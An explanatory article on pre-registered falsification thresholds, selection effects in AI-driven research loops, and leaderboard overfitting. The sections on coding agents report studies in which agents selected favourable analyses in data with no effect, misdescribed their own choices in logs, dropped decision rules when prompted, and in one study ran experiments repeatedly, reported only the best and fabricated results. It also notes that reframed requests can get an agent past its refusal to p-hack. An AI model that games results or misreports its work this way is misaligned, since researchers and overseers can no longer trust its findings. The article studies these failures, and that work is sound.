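# Pre-registered falsification thresholds in automated research, and whether they resist leaderboard-chasing

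## What a pre-registered falsification threshold is

A pre-registered falsification threshold is a numerical result at which a researcher agrees, before running an experiment, to abandon a claim. Pre-registration is the wider practice of writing down the hypothesis, analysis and decision rule before any results exist, with a date that other people can verify. Medicine and psychology adopted it to stop researchers from deciding what they were looking for after seeing the results. Pre-registration now matters in machine learning too, because AI agents run hundreds of experiments in a loop and keep whatever scores best.

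Suppose an agent is testing changes to a training recipe, such as the learning rate, batch size or network shape, and models trained with the standard recipe (the baseline) average 80.0% accuracy. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order in which the examples arrive. Accuracy varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so about one run in three falls outside the range from 79.6% to 80.4% even when the recipe hasn't changed. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), a preprint on automated research for spacecraft control, uses $f(\theta; s)$ for the score of one training run of configuration $\theta$ at seed $s$, and $F(\theta)$ for the average over seeds. A single run doesn't give $F$, which is the quantity that claims are about.

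Now the agent proposes a new learning-rate schedule and claims that it adds at least one point. Before the test, the researcher registers a rule. The agent will train the new recipe once, with a fresh seed. A score of 81.0% or more (the success threshold) will count as support, a score of 80.2% or less (the falsification threshold) will count as refutation, and anything in between will be inconclusive. These figures are only illustrative; good thresholds depend on the noise, the number of runs and how serious each kind of mistake would be. A negative result here means any valid test in which the score misses the success threshold, whether the test refutes the claim or is inconclusive.

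Two numbers are needed because, if the registration records only a vague hope of improvement, a score of 80.7% can be written up as a modest success. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026), a preprint on agents that repair computer clusters, calls this after-the-fact framing of ambiguous results the most common failure of demonstration-style evaluations. Its remedy is a decision matrix, written before the runs, that pairs each possible result with a conclusion. The preprint acknowledges that this sometimes makes the published claims weaker than the data could have supported under a framing chosen afterwards. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) similarly gives every paid experiment a dated registration that includes branches for a null and an adverse result. Two of those branches came true, and the preprint concedes that these outcomes were unwelcome.

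Falsification thresholds are related to the more familiar null hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is the assumption that the change has no effect, and the p-value is the probability, if that assumption is true, of a result at least as favourable as the one observed. A run at 80.8% is two standard deviations above the baseline, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. Many journals would call that significant, but it is inconclusive under the rule above because the claimed improvement was a full point. A run at 80.4% has a p-value of about 0.16, which fails to reject the null hypothesis but doesn't refute the claim either. Only a falsification threshold sets in advance what result would refute it.

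AI agents can write such rules themselves. In *rTaste* (2026), a preprint on the research judgment of AI agents, six models registered experiments in a fixed form built around one statistic, a relation such as "greater than", and a threshold. Of 213 sound experiments with a plain threshold, 96 produced the event that the agent had registered, so the agents did set thresholds that they could miss. But a form with a single threshold records only whether the event occurred, so it doesn't distinguish which of the 117 misses failed badly and which fell just short.

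It also matters which data the score comes from. The validation set is the data whose scores guide the search. The holdout is data that the search never sees, and the researcher uses it to judge what the search found. The evaluator is the code and data that compute the score, and in a sound design the searcher cannot alter it. Deep Learning with Python's *Fundamentals of ML* uses the term "held-out validation data" for data on which the model does not train, which can be confused with the holdout. It describes how performance on this data improves, peaks and then declines as the model learns patterns peculiar to the training data, a decline known as overfitting. But an agent that reads the validation score after every run has still used the validation data, and may end up with a recipe that suits those particular examples. When the score rises in this way without an equal gain on new data,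 it is called adaptive overfitting.

### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it. Statistical claims were a problem for him because no single run strictly contradicts a claim like "this change adds a point". A run that shows no gain may have had an unlucky seed. He answered that scientists must adopt a rule for when an improbable result counts as a refutation. A pre-registered falsification threshold is a rule of this kind, recorded before the results are known.

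The practice of recording a study's plan before its results exist came from medicine. From 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors refused to publish new clinical trials unless researchers had entered them in a public registry before the first patient enrolled. This made it harder to hide a trial with unwelcome results or change its main outcome. Registered reports, which the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013, go further. Reviewers judge the question and method before the data exist, and the journal commits to publishing the result whatever it is.

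So far, automated research has mostly used lighter arrangements. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a preprint, relied on a dated research log, which recorded the plans for two follow-up studies before their first runs. It also discloses that its authors added four random seeds after seeing the results of the first four. A disclosed and dated departure from the plan is called a deviation. It doesn't void the study, and disclosing it lets readers see which runs the plan covered.

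### The search loop

A search loop is an automated cycle in which an agent proposes a change, tests it, keeps or discards it, and starts again. The best-known example is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, released in March 2026. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes its three files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the model and the training code, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains the human's instructions in plain language.

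Each run trains a small language model for exactly five minutes. The evaluator then computes validation bits per byte, which is roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not trained on. A lower score is better. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* points out that this measure does not depend on the model's vocabulary size, so the agent can change the architecture and still get a fair comparison. The agent keeps a change only if it improves the score. It can run about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night.

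The results drew a lot of attention. VentureBeat reported an overnight run of 126 experiments that lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, and a two-day run of about 700 changes, of which the agent kept roughly 20. Those 20 also worked on larger models, and together they cut the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019) from 2.02 hours to 1.80 on a public leaderboard. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, relays the complaint that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the older automated search for good architectures and settings. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker than his agent, which writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments.

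The keep rule has no margin and no falsification threshold. Any improvement on the best score so far satisfies it, however small, and the comparison uses a single run.

Users quickly spotted the difficulty. One, alexisthual, asked Karpathy on GitHub whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. VentureBeat quotes Karpathy's reply that these are "real and substantial gains", but he was answering someone else, who had asked whether a drop from 0.9979 to 0.9697 was noticeable in practice. The evidence that Karpathy acknowledged the risk to the validation set is second-hand. It comes from adlrocha, who writes that he did so in the discussion thread. adlrocha adds that some gains from one session failed to replicate in the next, and quotes Karpathy's comment that "these things are fragile".

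The argument continued on Hacker News, in hopechong's thread *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026). One user asked whether the improvements were useful in general or "just industrialized overfitting" to one combination of model, dataset and hardware. Another replied that nobody holds human researchers to a higher standard. A third worried instead that a change may speed up the first five minutes of training but leave the model worse off in the long run. A cleaner validation set would not help with that, because the problem would be using a five-minute score as a proxy for quality.

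Karpathy's design usefully prevents the agent from changing the evaluator. But *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which copies the design for a speech task, reports that people who scaled up the loop named the validation metric as its central weakness, because a measure optimized hard enough stops tracking what it was meant to measure (Goodhart's law). *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) lists ways that loops with a single score go wrong, including changing the seed and narrowing the validation split. Leaderboard-chasing means working to raise a score that is also a rank in a public table, whether or not the underlying capability improves.

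### What selection produces on its own

The retort about human researchers has some merit, but it does not account for the number of attempts. A loop that makes enough attempts can report gains that do not exist, even without cheating.

Suppose many earlier runs have precisely established the earlier recipe's baseline average of 80.0%. The agent tries 100 changes, none of which has any true effect, and runs each one once. The scores are 100 draws from the same bell curve, centred on 80.0% with a standard deviation of 0.4. The largest of 100 such draws is, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the centre, so the best change will look about 1.0 point better than the baseline, and the agent will report about 81.0%.

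That is the success threshold registered earlier. A threshold of 81.0% is strict for one change picked before the test, because a useless change clears it only about 0.6% of the time. But the chance that at least one of 100 useless changes clears it is 46%.

The expected best score keeps growing with the number of attempts $N$, though slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. The reason takes two lines. Let $M$ be the largest of $N$ draws, measured in standard deviations. For any positive $t$,

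$$e^{t\,E[M]} \le E[e^{tM}] \le N e^{t^2/2},$$

where the first step is Jensen's inequality and the second replaces the largest term by the sum of all $N$. Taking logarithms gives $E[M] \le (\ln N)/t + t/2$, and the best choice of $t$ turns the right-hand side into $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. This is a ceiling, and for realistic numbers of attempts the true value sits somewhat below it.

| Useless changes tried | Expected best, in standard deviations | Apparent gain in the example, in points | $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ |
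|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 700 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 4.3 |

Because the growth is slow, most of the damage occurs in the first few dozen attempts, so even a small search is not safe. For the same reason, a threshold that rises with the number of attempts doesn't have to rise very far.

A loop that keeps every new best score also produces a misleading record. If none of the 100 changes has any effect, the agent will still keep four or five of them on average, each scoring slightly better than the last, and the plot will look like steady progress. With 700 useless changes, it would keep about six. Karpathy's agent kept around 20, which is some evidence that his gains were not all luck, though the comparison is rough because it assumes that every run is equally noisy. The speed-up on larger models is better evidence because it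 came from a test outside the loop. Neither result shows which of the 20 changes helped.

Luck with the seed is the easier part to remove. If the change is useless, the expected score drops back to 80.0% when the winning recipe is retrained with fresh seeds. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* ends its search with this check. It measures the seed noise for each problem, then reruns the best configuration to see whether the improvement exceeds that noise by a fixed margin.

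Fresh seeds don't correct for luck with the validation data, which can have a large effect when the validation set is small. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* measured this effect with GEPA, a program that rewrites a language model's instructions and selects among the versions by their validation scores. On two text-classification tasks, with 16 validation items, the chosen version's score implied a gain of 25.0 points. On 600 separate items, the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. A 25-point gain on 16 items is a difference of four answers, and GEPA had 114 candidate versions on one task and 80 on the other, which gave it many chances to find one that gained four answers by luck. With 256 validation items, the implied gains shrank to 3.0 and 3.7 points, against real gains of 0.8 and 1.9. The larger set removed most of the exaggeration, but the implied gains were still about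 twice the real gains or more.

A reader judging a reported gain of one point needs to know who set the threshold and whether they could still change it after scores started coming in. The reader also needs to know who holds the test data, how much the search had already learned from it, and who sees the failed attempts. Without a trial ledger, which is a complete record of every attempt that researchers and agents can add to but not change, outsiders cannot tell whether the gain is the best result of one attempt or of seven hundred.

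## How people and agents select favourable results

A search loop that tries a hundred useless recipes gets its false gain from the noise between runs. Researchers can also produce a false result from existing data through specification search, also called p-hacking. They try many analyses of the same data and report one because its result is favourable. Choosing which outcome to measure, which participants to leave out or which variables to control for can each look harmless on its own.

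The arithmetic is similar to that of the search loop. If an effect doesn't exist, a valid test has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05, the usual cut-off for significance. With six independent outcomes, the chance that at least one falls below it is 26%. In the preprint *Inference After Coding Agents*, the economists Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated a program that picks the smallest of six p-values 80% of the time and otherwise picks one at random. By their formula, it will report a significant effect in 22% of datasets that contain no effect.

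Language models have given researchers more settings to search over. Researchers now use them to label data, for example to mark which of ten thousand posts are hostile, and then test a hypothesis on the labels. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026) point out that a researcher can tune the prompt, the output format or the parameters that control how the model generates text until the desired result appears.

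### Forking paths

Specification search is sometimes cheating, but the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in 2013 that analysts can get the same false results without intending to shape them. They called this the "garden of forking paths", and *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) summarizes their argument. An analyst looks at the data, makes a sensible choice and perhaps runs only one test, but different data would have led the same analyst to a different sensible choice.

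Gunsilius and colleagues use the example of a study of how a higher minimum wage affects employment. The analyst could study teenagers or adults, and it's natural to concentrate on teenagers if their employment seems to have changed more. The test for teenagers may be correct in itself, but the p-value no longer has its usual meaning because the analyst used the same data to choose the group and to test it.

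Even a mild leaning has a measurable cost. Suppose that there are two possible analyses and that neither effect exists. The analyst picks the first analysis with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is the p-value it would give, and otherwise picks the second. When there is no effect, $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the analyst picks the first analysis half the time. Among those occasions, the chance that its p-value is below some level $u$ is

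$$\Pr(p \le u \mid \text{chosen}) = \frac{\int_0^u (1-t)\,dt}{1/2} = 2u - u^2.$$

At $u = 0.05$ this comes to 0.0975. The analyst reports false positives at almost twice the test's nominal rate, even though they choose partly at random and never require a significant result.

There are often many sensible ways to analyse the same data. Allen and Peterson cite a 2018 project in which 29 research teams analysed identical data on one question. Their estimates ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89, slightly below no effect, to 2.93, nearly a tripling of the odds. Neither the teams' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained the spread. AI agents also differ. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same stock-market data and the same six hypotheses, and the agents diverged substantially in what they chose to measure.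 Analysts can differ like this without being biased, but someone who wants a particular answer can probably find a defensible analysis that gives it.

### A finding from data that contain none

Gunsilius and colleagues tested what coding agents do when someone asks for a finding but the data contain no real effect. They simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary trial of an employment support programme. Each dataset had 2,000 participants across four sites, with half of those at each site randomly assigned to the programme. The programme had no effect on any of the nine outcomes, which included employment, earnings and psychological distress, at either six or twelve months.

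The agent received the data and a codebook that specified the general type of regression but left the agent to choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the participants to include and the exact specification. The prompt applied fairly gentle pressure by academic or commercial standards. It stated that a team needed a "compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study", invited the agent to explore the data as it saw fit, and asked it to explain its choice and discuss the exploratory nature of the finding.

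A single test fixed in advance would have been significant about 5% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97 of 99 usable datasets, or 98%. The rate was 88% for OpenAI's stronger GPT-6.1-Sol, 74% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 54% for Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 5.5. An agent that tested all 18 combinations of outcome and date and reported the best would find a significant result about 60% of the time if the outcomes were independent. Three of the four agents exceeded that rate, so they were probably also searching over subgroups or specifications.

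The inflated false-positive rate came entirely from the choice of which program to report, not from the code the agents wrote. In a companion simulation, Gunsilius and colleagues ran the programs that Luna had settled on against thousands of new datasets that contained no real effect. The programs gave a significant result 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, as they should.

Simulated data might encourage odd behaviour, so the economists repeated the experiment with data from three published studies. For two of the studies, they shuffled the record of who had received the treatment, which removes any real effect and leaves the rest of the data unchanged. For the third, they added a treatment that nobody had received. Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of these 102 datasets.

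The agents' selection is somewhat excusable, because a team that asks for one compelling finding partly invites it, and a promising lead for the next study claims less than an established fact. But the reports often did not make clear that their findings were only leads. Depending on the agent, between 31% and 85% of the reports with a significant finding opened without any concrete reason to doubt it. The experiment also held the prompt fixed, so it did not capture the further selection that occurs when a person reads the first result, rewords the request and tries again.

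### Why the agents' own corrections did not help

The agents often recognised the problem of multiple testing. Statisticians address it with a multiplicity correction, which makes each test harder to pass as the number of tests grows. The simplest, Bonferroni's, multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's is slightly more lenient but treats the smallest p-value in the same way. In the simulated trial, Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all their significant findings, typically for more than 300 tests by their own counts. Luna corrected 58% of its findings.

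None of the agents ever returned the corrected p-value for its single compelling finding. Their written reports gave the corrected figure in the opening for only 7% to 25% of significant findings.

A valid correction has to cover a list of analyses fixed before anyone sees the data, including those the agent would have reported if the data had come out differently. The agents counted only the tests they happened to run, so moving the corrected figure to the top would not be enough.

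Gunsilius and colleagues show the consequences with data from a famous 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, which covered 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from \$4.25 to \$5.05. They asked the agent, Sol, for the most statistically compelling finding that it could justify. Sol ran 26 specifications, and its Holm correction raised the p-value of its chosen result from 0.027 to 0.70, so the result was no longer significant. Gunsilius and colleagues then reran Sol many times on random subsets of the restaurants. The number of tests that it counted varied from 6 to 194, and at least a quarter of the reruns settled on an analysis outside the original 26. Sol's original list was therefore too short to make the correction valid. Across the reruns, there were 129 distinct analyses, and a Bonferroni correction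 over just 38 would raise the original p-value to 1.

Inconsistent correction can also discard real effects. On 49 simulated datasets with a moderate true effect, Sol reported the same analysis every time, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 of the runs and made no correction in the other nine. Only 30 of the 49 findings survived, compared with 39 under the economists' own method, which reruns the agent to estimate how far its choice depended on the result. Some of Sol's runs had almost the same evidence but led to opposite conclusions because only one applied a correction.

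### When agents decline to select

Sonnet behaved much better on the restaurant data than it had on the simulated trial. Luna was more likely to choose its original analysis when that analysis looked good, choosing it in 12.6% of the subsets where the p-value was at least as low as the original and in 7.2% of the others. Sonnet showed no such difference. On the full data, it explicitly declined to lead with the most compelling result, because it had looked at about 30 results and the smallest p-value would overstate the evidence.

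Sonnet mentioned Card and Krueger's paper in 18.7% of its logs, so it may have shown no significant sign of selection because it recognised the data. To test this, Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the variable names, the years and the places, and Sonnet still showed none. Yet the same model reported a significant finding in 74% of the trials where nothing had happened, so a model's good behaviour on one task is evidently a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

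An agent's description of its own conduct can also be a poor guide to how it chose a result. In another test, Luna received survey data from 46 countries and a request from a fictional researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, who wanted the most compelling finding about immigration and support for welfare. Luna ran one regression on each of six outcomes, which it described in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". It then chose the outcome with what it called "the clearest negative estimate". When the economists reran the test on subsets of the data, Luna chose that analysis in 79 of 500 subsets where the result was at least as favourable as the original, but in only 32 of 500 where it was less favourable. The log may accurately describe how Luna began, but the results still influenced its choice.

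Reviewing a finished analysis won't necessarily catch this kind of selection. In the restaurant study, an AI reviewer judged 98.5% of Luna's analyses methodologically sound. But for two of the main decisions, how to measure employment and whether to adjust for differences between restaurant chains, Luna took each option at least twice as often when that option gave the most significant result. Each choice was defensible, and only the pattern across many reruns revealed the selection.

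Findings about particular models also go out of date quickly. Earlier in 2026, Miao and colleagues reported that coding agents with pro- or anti-immigration personas produced results that matched those personas. Gunsilius and colleagues got much the same result with Claude Sonnet 4.6: 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found significant negative effects, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found significant positive ones. With Sonnet 5.5 and Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona. Gunsilius and colleagues also cite Queen and Zou (2026), who found that most results about language models disappear or weaken within 15 months of publication. The figures of 54% to 98% may well do the same. But the disappearance of one bias doesn't mean the others have gone. Luna's results didn't follow its persona, but it still found an effect in 97 of 99 empty datasets.

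### Selection in working tools

The same behaviour has appeared in commercial use. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Meta built to help its staff with A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users. The language model chooses which procedures to run and in what order, while conventional code computes every number the agent reports. This protects well against invented figures but much less against selection, because an accurate number can still come from a week chosen for its favourable result.

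Daley and colleagues report that the agent recommended p-hacking in "a number of sessions", such as removing the readings from unfavourable days, but they don't give a rate. Some of the pressure came from users, one of whom asked whether the treatment group's result was significant in any seven-day period. A 28-day test contains four separate weeks, so even if the new version does nothing, the chance that at least one of them looks significant is about 19%. Allowing the week to start on any day gives 22 overlapping periods and raises the chance further.

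Another user told the agent that the result would become significant without a certain date, and asked it to look for valid reasons to remove that date. This request is subtler because it sounds like quality control. In the working paper *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, Asher and colleagues (2026) studied how the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex respond to such pressure. Daley and colleagues cite it as showing that this sort of reframing can get past an agent's refusal to p-hack. A refusal therefore depends partly on whether the request sounds improper, and a user who sincerely believes the bad day was an anomaly may get the same help as one who doesn't.

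Before the agent existed, analysts' time limited how many comparisons anyone could make. Now each extra metric or time window takes seconds to check. Meta responds by auditing completed sessions for searches across metrics or dates, exclusions made after the fact, and decisions to extend an experiment after seeing the results. People debugging an experiment may examine any data they like, but a decision to launch should rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration that the team fixed before the experiment began.

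Luo, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two AI systems that generate hypotheses, write and run the code, and draft the paper. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which relays a report in *Science*, the systems ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome, and also fabricated results when experiments went badly. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said the behaviour took "a lot of sleuthing to track down". NDTV doesn't report how often it occurred, and both systems are older than the agents in the 2026 experiments.

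In the earlier training example, the best of five runs of the unchanged recipe will look about half a point better than the recipe really is. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, agreed that the findings should be taken seriously, and added that such systems already come with warnings about human oversight. But oversight is difficult when the paper reports only one of the five runs. Shah's team asks for logs of what the system tried, what failed and what it reported.

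### Choosing the analysis and choosing the verdict

Besides selecting among analyses, agents can keep the analyses fixed and change what counts as support. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "design layer", which contains the methodological choices, from a "verdict layer", which contains the rule that turns estimates into a conclusion. For example, the rule might be that a hypothesis has support if four of six estimates are negative and significant.

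Claude Code and Codex each completed 20 independent runs testing whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already used to study the same question. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 10% of its runs. When the prompt told it to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the figure rose to 90%, although the distribution of its estimates was essentially unchanged. Under that prompt, the agent had omitted the decision rule rather than loosened it.

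An agent can easily select favourable results if it has enough estimates. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run, and about a fifth of them were negative and significant. A typical run would therefore contain around ten results that seemed to support the hypothesis. Each run started with a written research design, which implied about 20 models on average, but every Claude Code run went beyond its own plan.

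A less direct prompt had a smaller effect. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave the agents the outlook of a researcher who opposed immigration, the agents changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. The team concludes that the danger lies in interpretation rather than estimation, which seems too strong as a general rule given the results of the simulated trial. Alizadeh and colleagues also examined all the estimates an agent produced, whereas Gunsilius and colleagues examined the one it chose to report, which can come from one end of a fair spread.

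Human teams' conclusions are also only loosely related to their test results. Among the 73 teams, the share of tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions.

More capable models may not solve the problem. Allen and Peterson gave fourteen models simulated data on hospital mergers with a known effect on prices, and varied only the hints about which conclusion would be welcome. The models that were most accurate without a hint often changed their conclusions most when given one. In the simulated trial, however, the more capable models, Opus and Sol, reported fewer false findings than Sonnet and Luna respectively. The two experiments used different tasks and models, and neither justifies choosing an analyst by its benchmark scores.

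A threshold fixed in advance determines how a score is judged. Under the rule registered for the training example, a score of 80.7% is inconclusive, however much the person who wrote the prompt wanted a success. Claude Code's omission suggests that someone other than the agent should apply the rule. But the threshold does not restrict how the score is obtained. An agent could run the recipe five times and submit only the best score, which would follow the rule but defeat its purpose, so the registration also has to specify the analysis and the number of runs.

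## How far leaderboards are overfitted

A registration can fix one researcher's analysis and number of runs, but other people may have been using the test data for years. Machine learning researchers usually compare their work on public benchmarks, with leaderboards that rank the scores. If people have tuned thousands of models against a test set, a new model may clear a registered threshold on it without being any better on new data.

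Leaderboard scores can mislead in four ways. Repeated tuning against the same test data causes adaptive overfitting. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. In selective submission, a developer tests many versions and publishes only the best score. The test itself may be faulty and reject correct answers or accept wrong ones.

A pre-registered threshold is most useful against selective submission, as long as the registration specifies the version under test and counts every attempt. It helps with adaptive overfitting only when the deciding test uses data not used in the search. It can't help with contamination or a faulty test, because the score then doesn't measure the claimed ability.

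### Two rebuilt test sets

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same two test sets for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures from ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones from a thousand. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the original procedures, to find out how much of the progress was real. They took 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images from the collection that had supplied the originals, and 10,000 new ImageNet images from the photo site Flickr, as the ImageNet team had done. They also copied the labelling instructions and paid online workers to pick the ImageNet pictures that matched each class.

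Every model's accuracy fell on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

A drop like this could have several causes. Let $L_S$ be a model's error rate on the old test set $S$, and $L_D$ its error rate over the whole population of images that $S$ represents. Let $L_{S'}$ and $L_{D'}$ be the same quantities for the new test set. Then

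$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

The term $L_S - L_D$ is the adaptivity gap, which grows when people fit their choices to the old test images. The term $L_D - L_{D'}$ is the distribution gap, which arises if the new images are harder. The remaining term is sampling error in the new test set, which is about one point either way with 10,000 images, so chance can't explain an 11-point drop.

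Recht and colleagues separated the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap by comparing older models with newer ones. Newer models came after more years of tuning on the same images, so if tuning had produced their gains, they should have lost the most on new images. In fact they lost the least. On CIFAR-10, a straight line fitted the results closely:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.69 \times \text{old accuracy} - 72.7.$$

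By this formula, a model that scores 90% on the old images gets about 79% on the new ones, and a model that scores 95% gets about 88%. A five-point improvement on the leaderboard corresponded to more than eight points on new data. The slope for ImageNet was lower, at 1.11, but still above 1. The rankings barely changed. ImageNet's top model fell to third place and the fourth-placed model rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images.

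Recht and colleagues concede that their method would miss overfitting if tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount, because neither the ranking nor the slope would change.

Recht and colleagues (2019) think the images in their new ImageNet test set were slightly harder than the originals, and a further experiment supports this. They built three versions of the new test set, all with correct labels, that differed in how often crowd workers had selected each picture as a match for its class. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the pictures selected most often, 3.2 points lower on an intermediate version, and 11.8 points lower on the version closest to the original. The choice of which correctly labelled pictures to include therefore moved scores by about 14 points. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas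 and colleagues, 2020) later measured the selection rates again and corrected a statistical bias in the matching. This left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained, which leaves limited room for adaptive overfitting.

### A hundred and twenty competitions

Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, usually splits each test set at random into a public part, whose scores everyone sees during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. Because the split is random, neither part should be harder than the other, so a large gap between the two scores suggests overfitting.

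*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private leaderboard scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It found little sign of adaptive overfitting. The evidence was less clear among the highest-scoring submissions, but any effect there was typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

Most of the exceptions had an identifiable cause. In a contest to decode brain recordings, the organisers had split the data by person rather than at random, so the public and private parts came from different people. A contest to classify the sentiment of reviews had 400 public test items and only 100 private ones. At 80% accuracy, the standard error (the typical chance error in a score) is 2 points on 400 items and 4 points on 100, so the two scores could easily differ by several points even without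 overfitting.

A large fall in rank is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks, as Roelofs and colleagues point out, because a tiny amount of noise reshuffles competitors when many have nearly the same score. Occasionally there is better evidence. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest to detect the Higgs boson, with almost 2,000 participants, in which Lubos Motl's team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. The team said that it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, which was in effect a small search loop against the leaderboard. The curve of that score had a sharp peak with no counterpart on the private data.

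Other Kaggle evidence is harder to generalize from. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots contests with unusually large average gaps between public and private scores, which shows that such gaps exist but not how common they are. *MLE-bench* (2024) compares AI agents with the human results of past Kaggle contests. It uses the private leaderboards because its team found that some submissions had overfitted the public ones.

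Roelofs and colleagues conclude that substantial overfitting is unlikely in ordinary machine learning work, and even question whether limiting the reuse of test sets does much good. Their evidence comes from people who sent predictions to a server and got back a score. These people could not see the answers, and most of them were using familiar kinds of model.

### Why the damage was small

One explanation is that competing models make many of the same mistakes. Suppose two models, each 80% accurate, take a test of 10,000 images. If their mistakes are independent, exactly one of them will be right on about 32% of the images, and the standard error of the difference between their scores is 0.57 points. If exactly one is right on just 5% of the images, the standard error falls to 0.22 points. Luck then inflates the higher of the two scores by less. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*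 (2019) found that image classifiers of the time were highly similar, and that this kept the test set useful for longer. It adds that better models also tend to be more alike, so overfitting can become harder as a field advances.

Recht and colleagues offer two related explanations, but found little evidence to favour either. Researchers may informally follow something like the rule in *The Ladder* (2015), an algorithm that restricts what competitors learn from a test set. Or the usual methods may produce only a narrow range of models, because everyone trains similar networks on the same data.

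Both explanations depend on how people usually work, so they give less reason to trust an agent that can write any program, or a leaderboard that lets developers discard their worst results.

### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by popular vote. A user enters a prompt and picks the better of two anonymous answers, and a statistical model converts millions of these choices into scores. New prompts arrive every day, so the platform doesn't rely on a fixed test set that becomes less reliable with reuse, but developers can still be selective about what they submit.

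*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) tracked anonymous models on the site from January to March 2025. Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten during the period. Developers could publish the best variant and withhold the other scores. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began investigating after noticing that users saw Cohere's model less often than rival models.

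Even if all 27 variants were equally good, the best score would be 2.0 standard errors too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted one model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had an uncertainty of roughly 21 points either way. If that range is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best score among 27 identical entries would be about 22 points too high on average.

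LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two copies' intervals overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. This is correct, since the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 times the standard error of the difference. But a developer who publishes only the better score still benefits from that noise.

The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues put the simulated benefit of testing ten variants at about 100 points in one passage, but the benefit of testing 20 at only about 50 in another. LMArena replied that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That estimate implies a standard error of roughly 5 points, so testing 27 equally good variants would raise the best score by about 10. A 100-point gain from ten variants would require their scores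 to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than the noise in Arena's votes. Most of that simulated gain must therefore come from real differences in quality. Choosing a better product is legitimate, and LMArena defends private testing partly on that ground. The gain from luck is probably tens of points at most, though that can still change a ranking.

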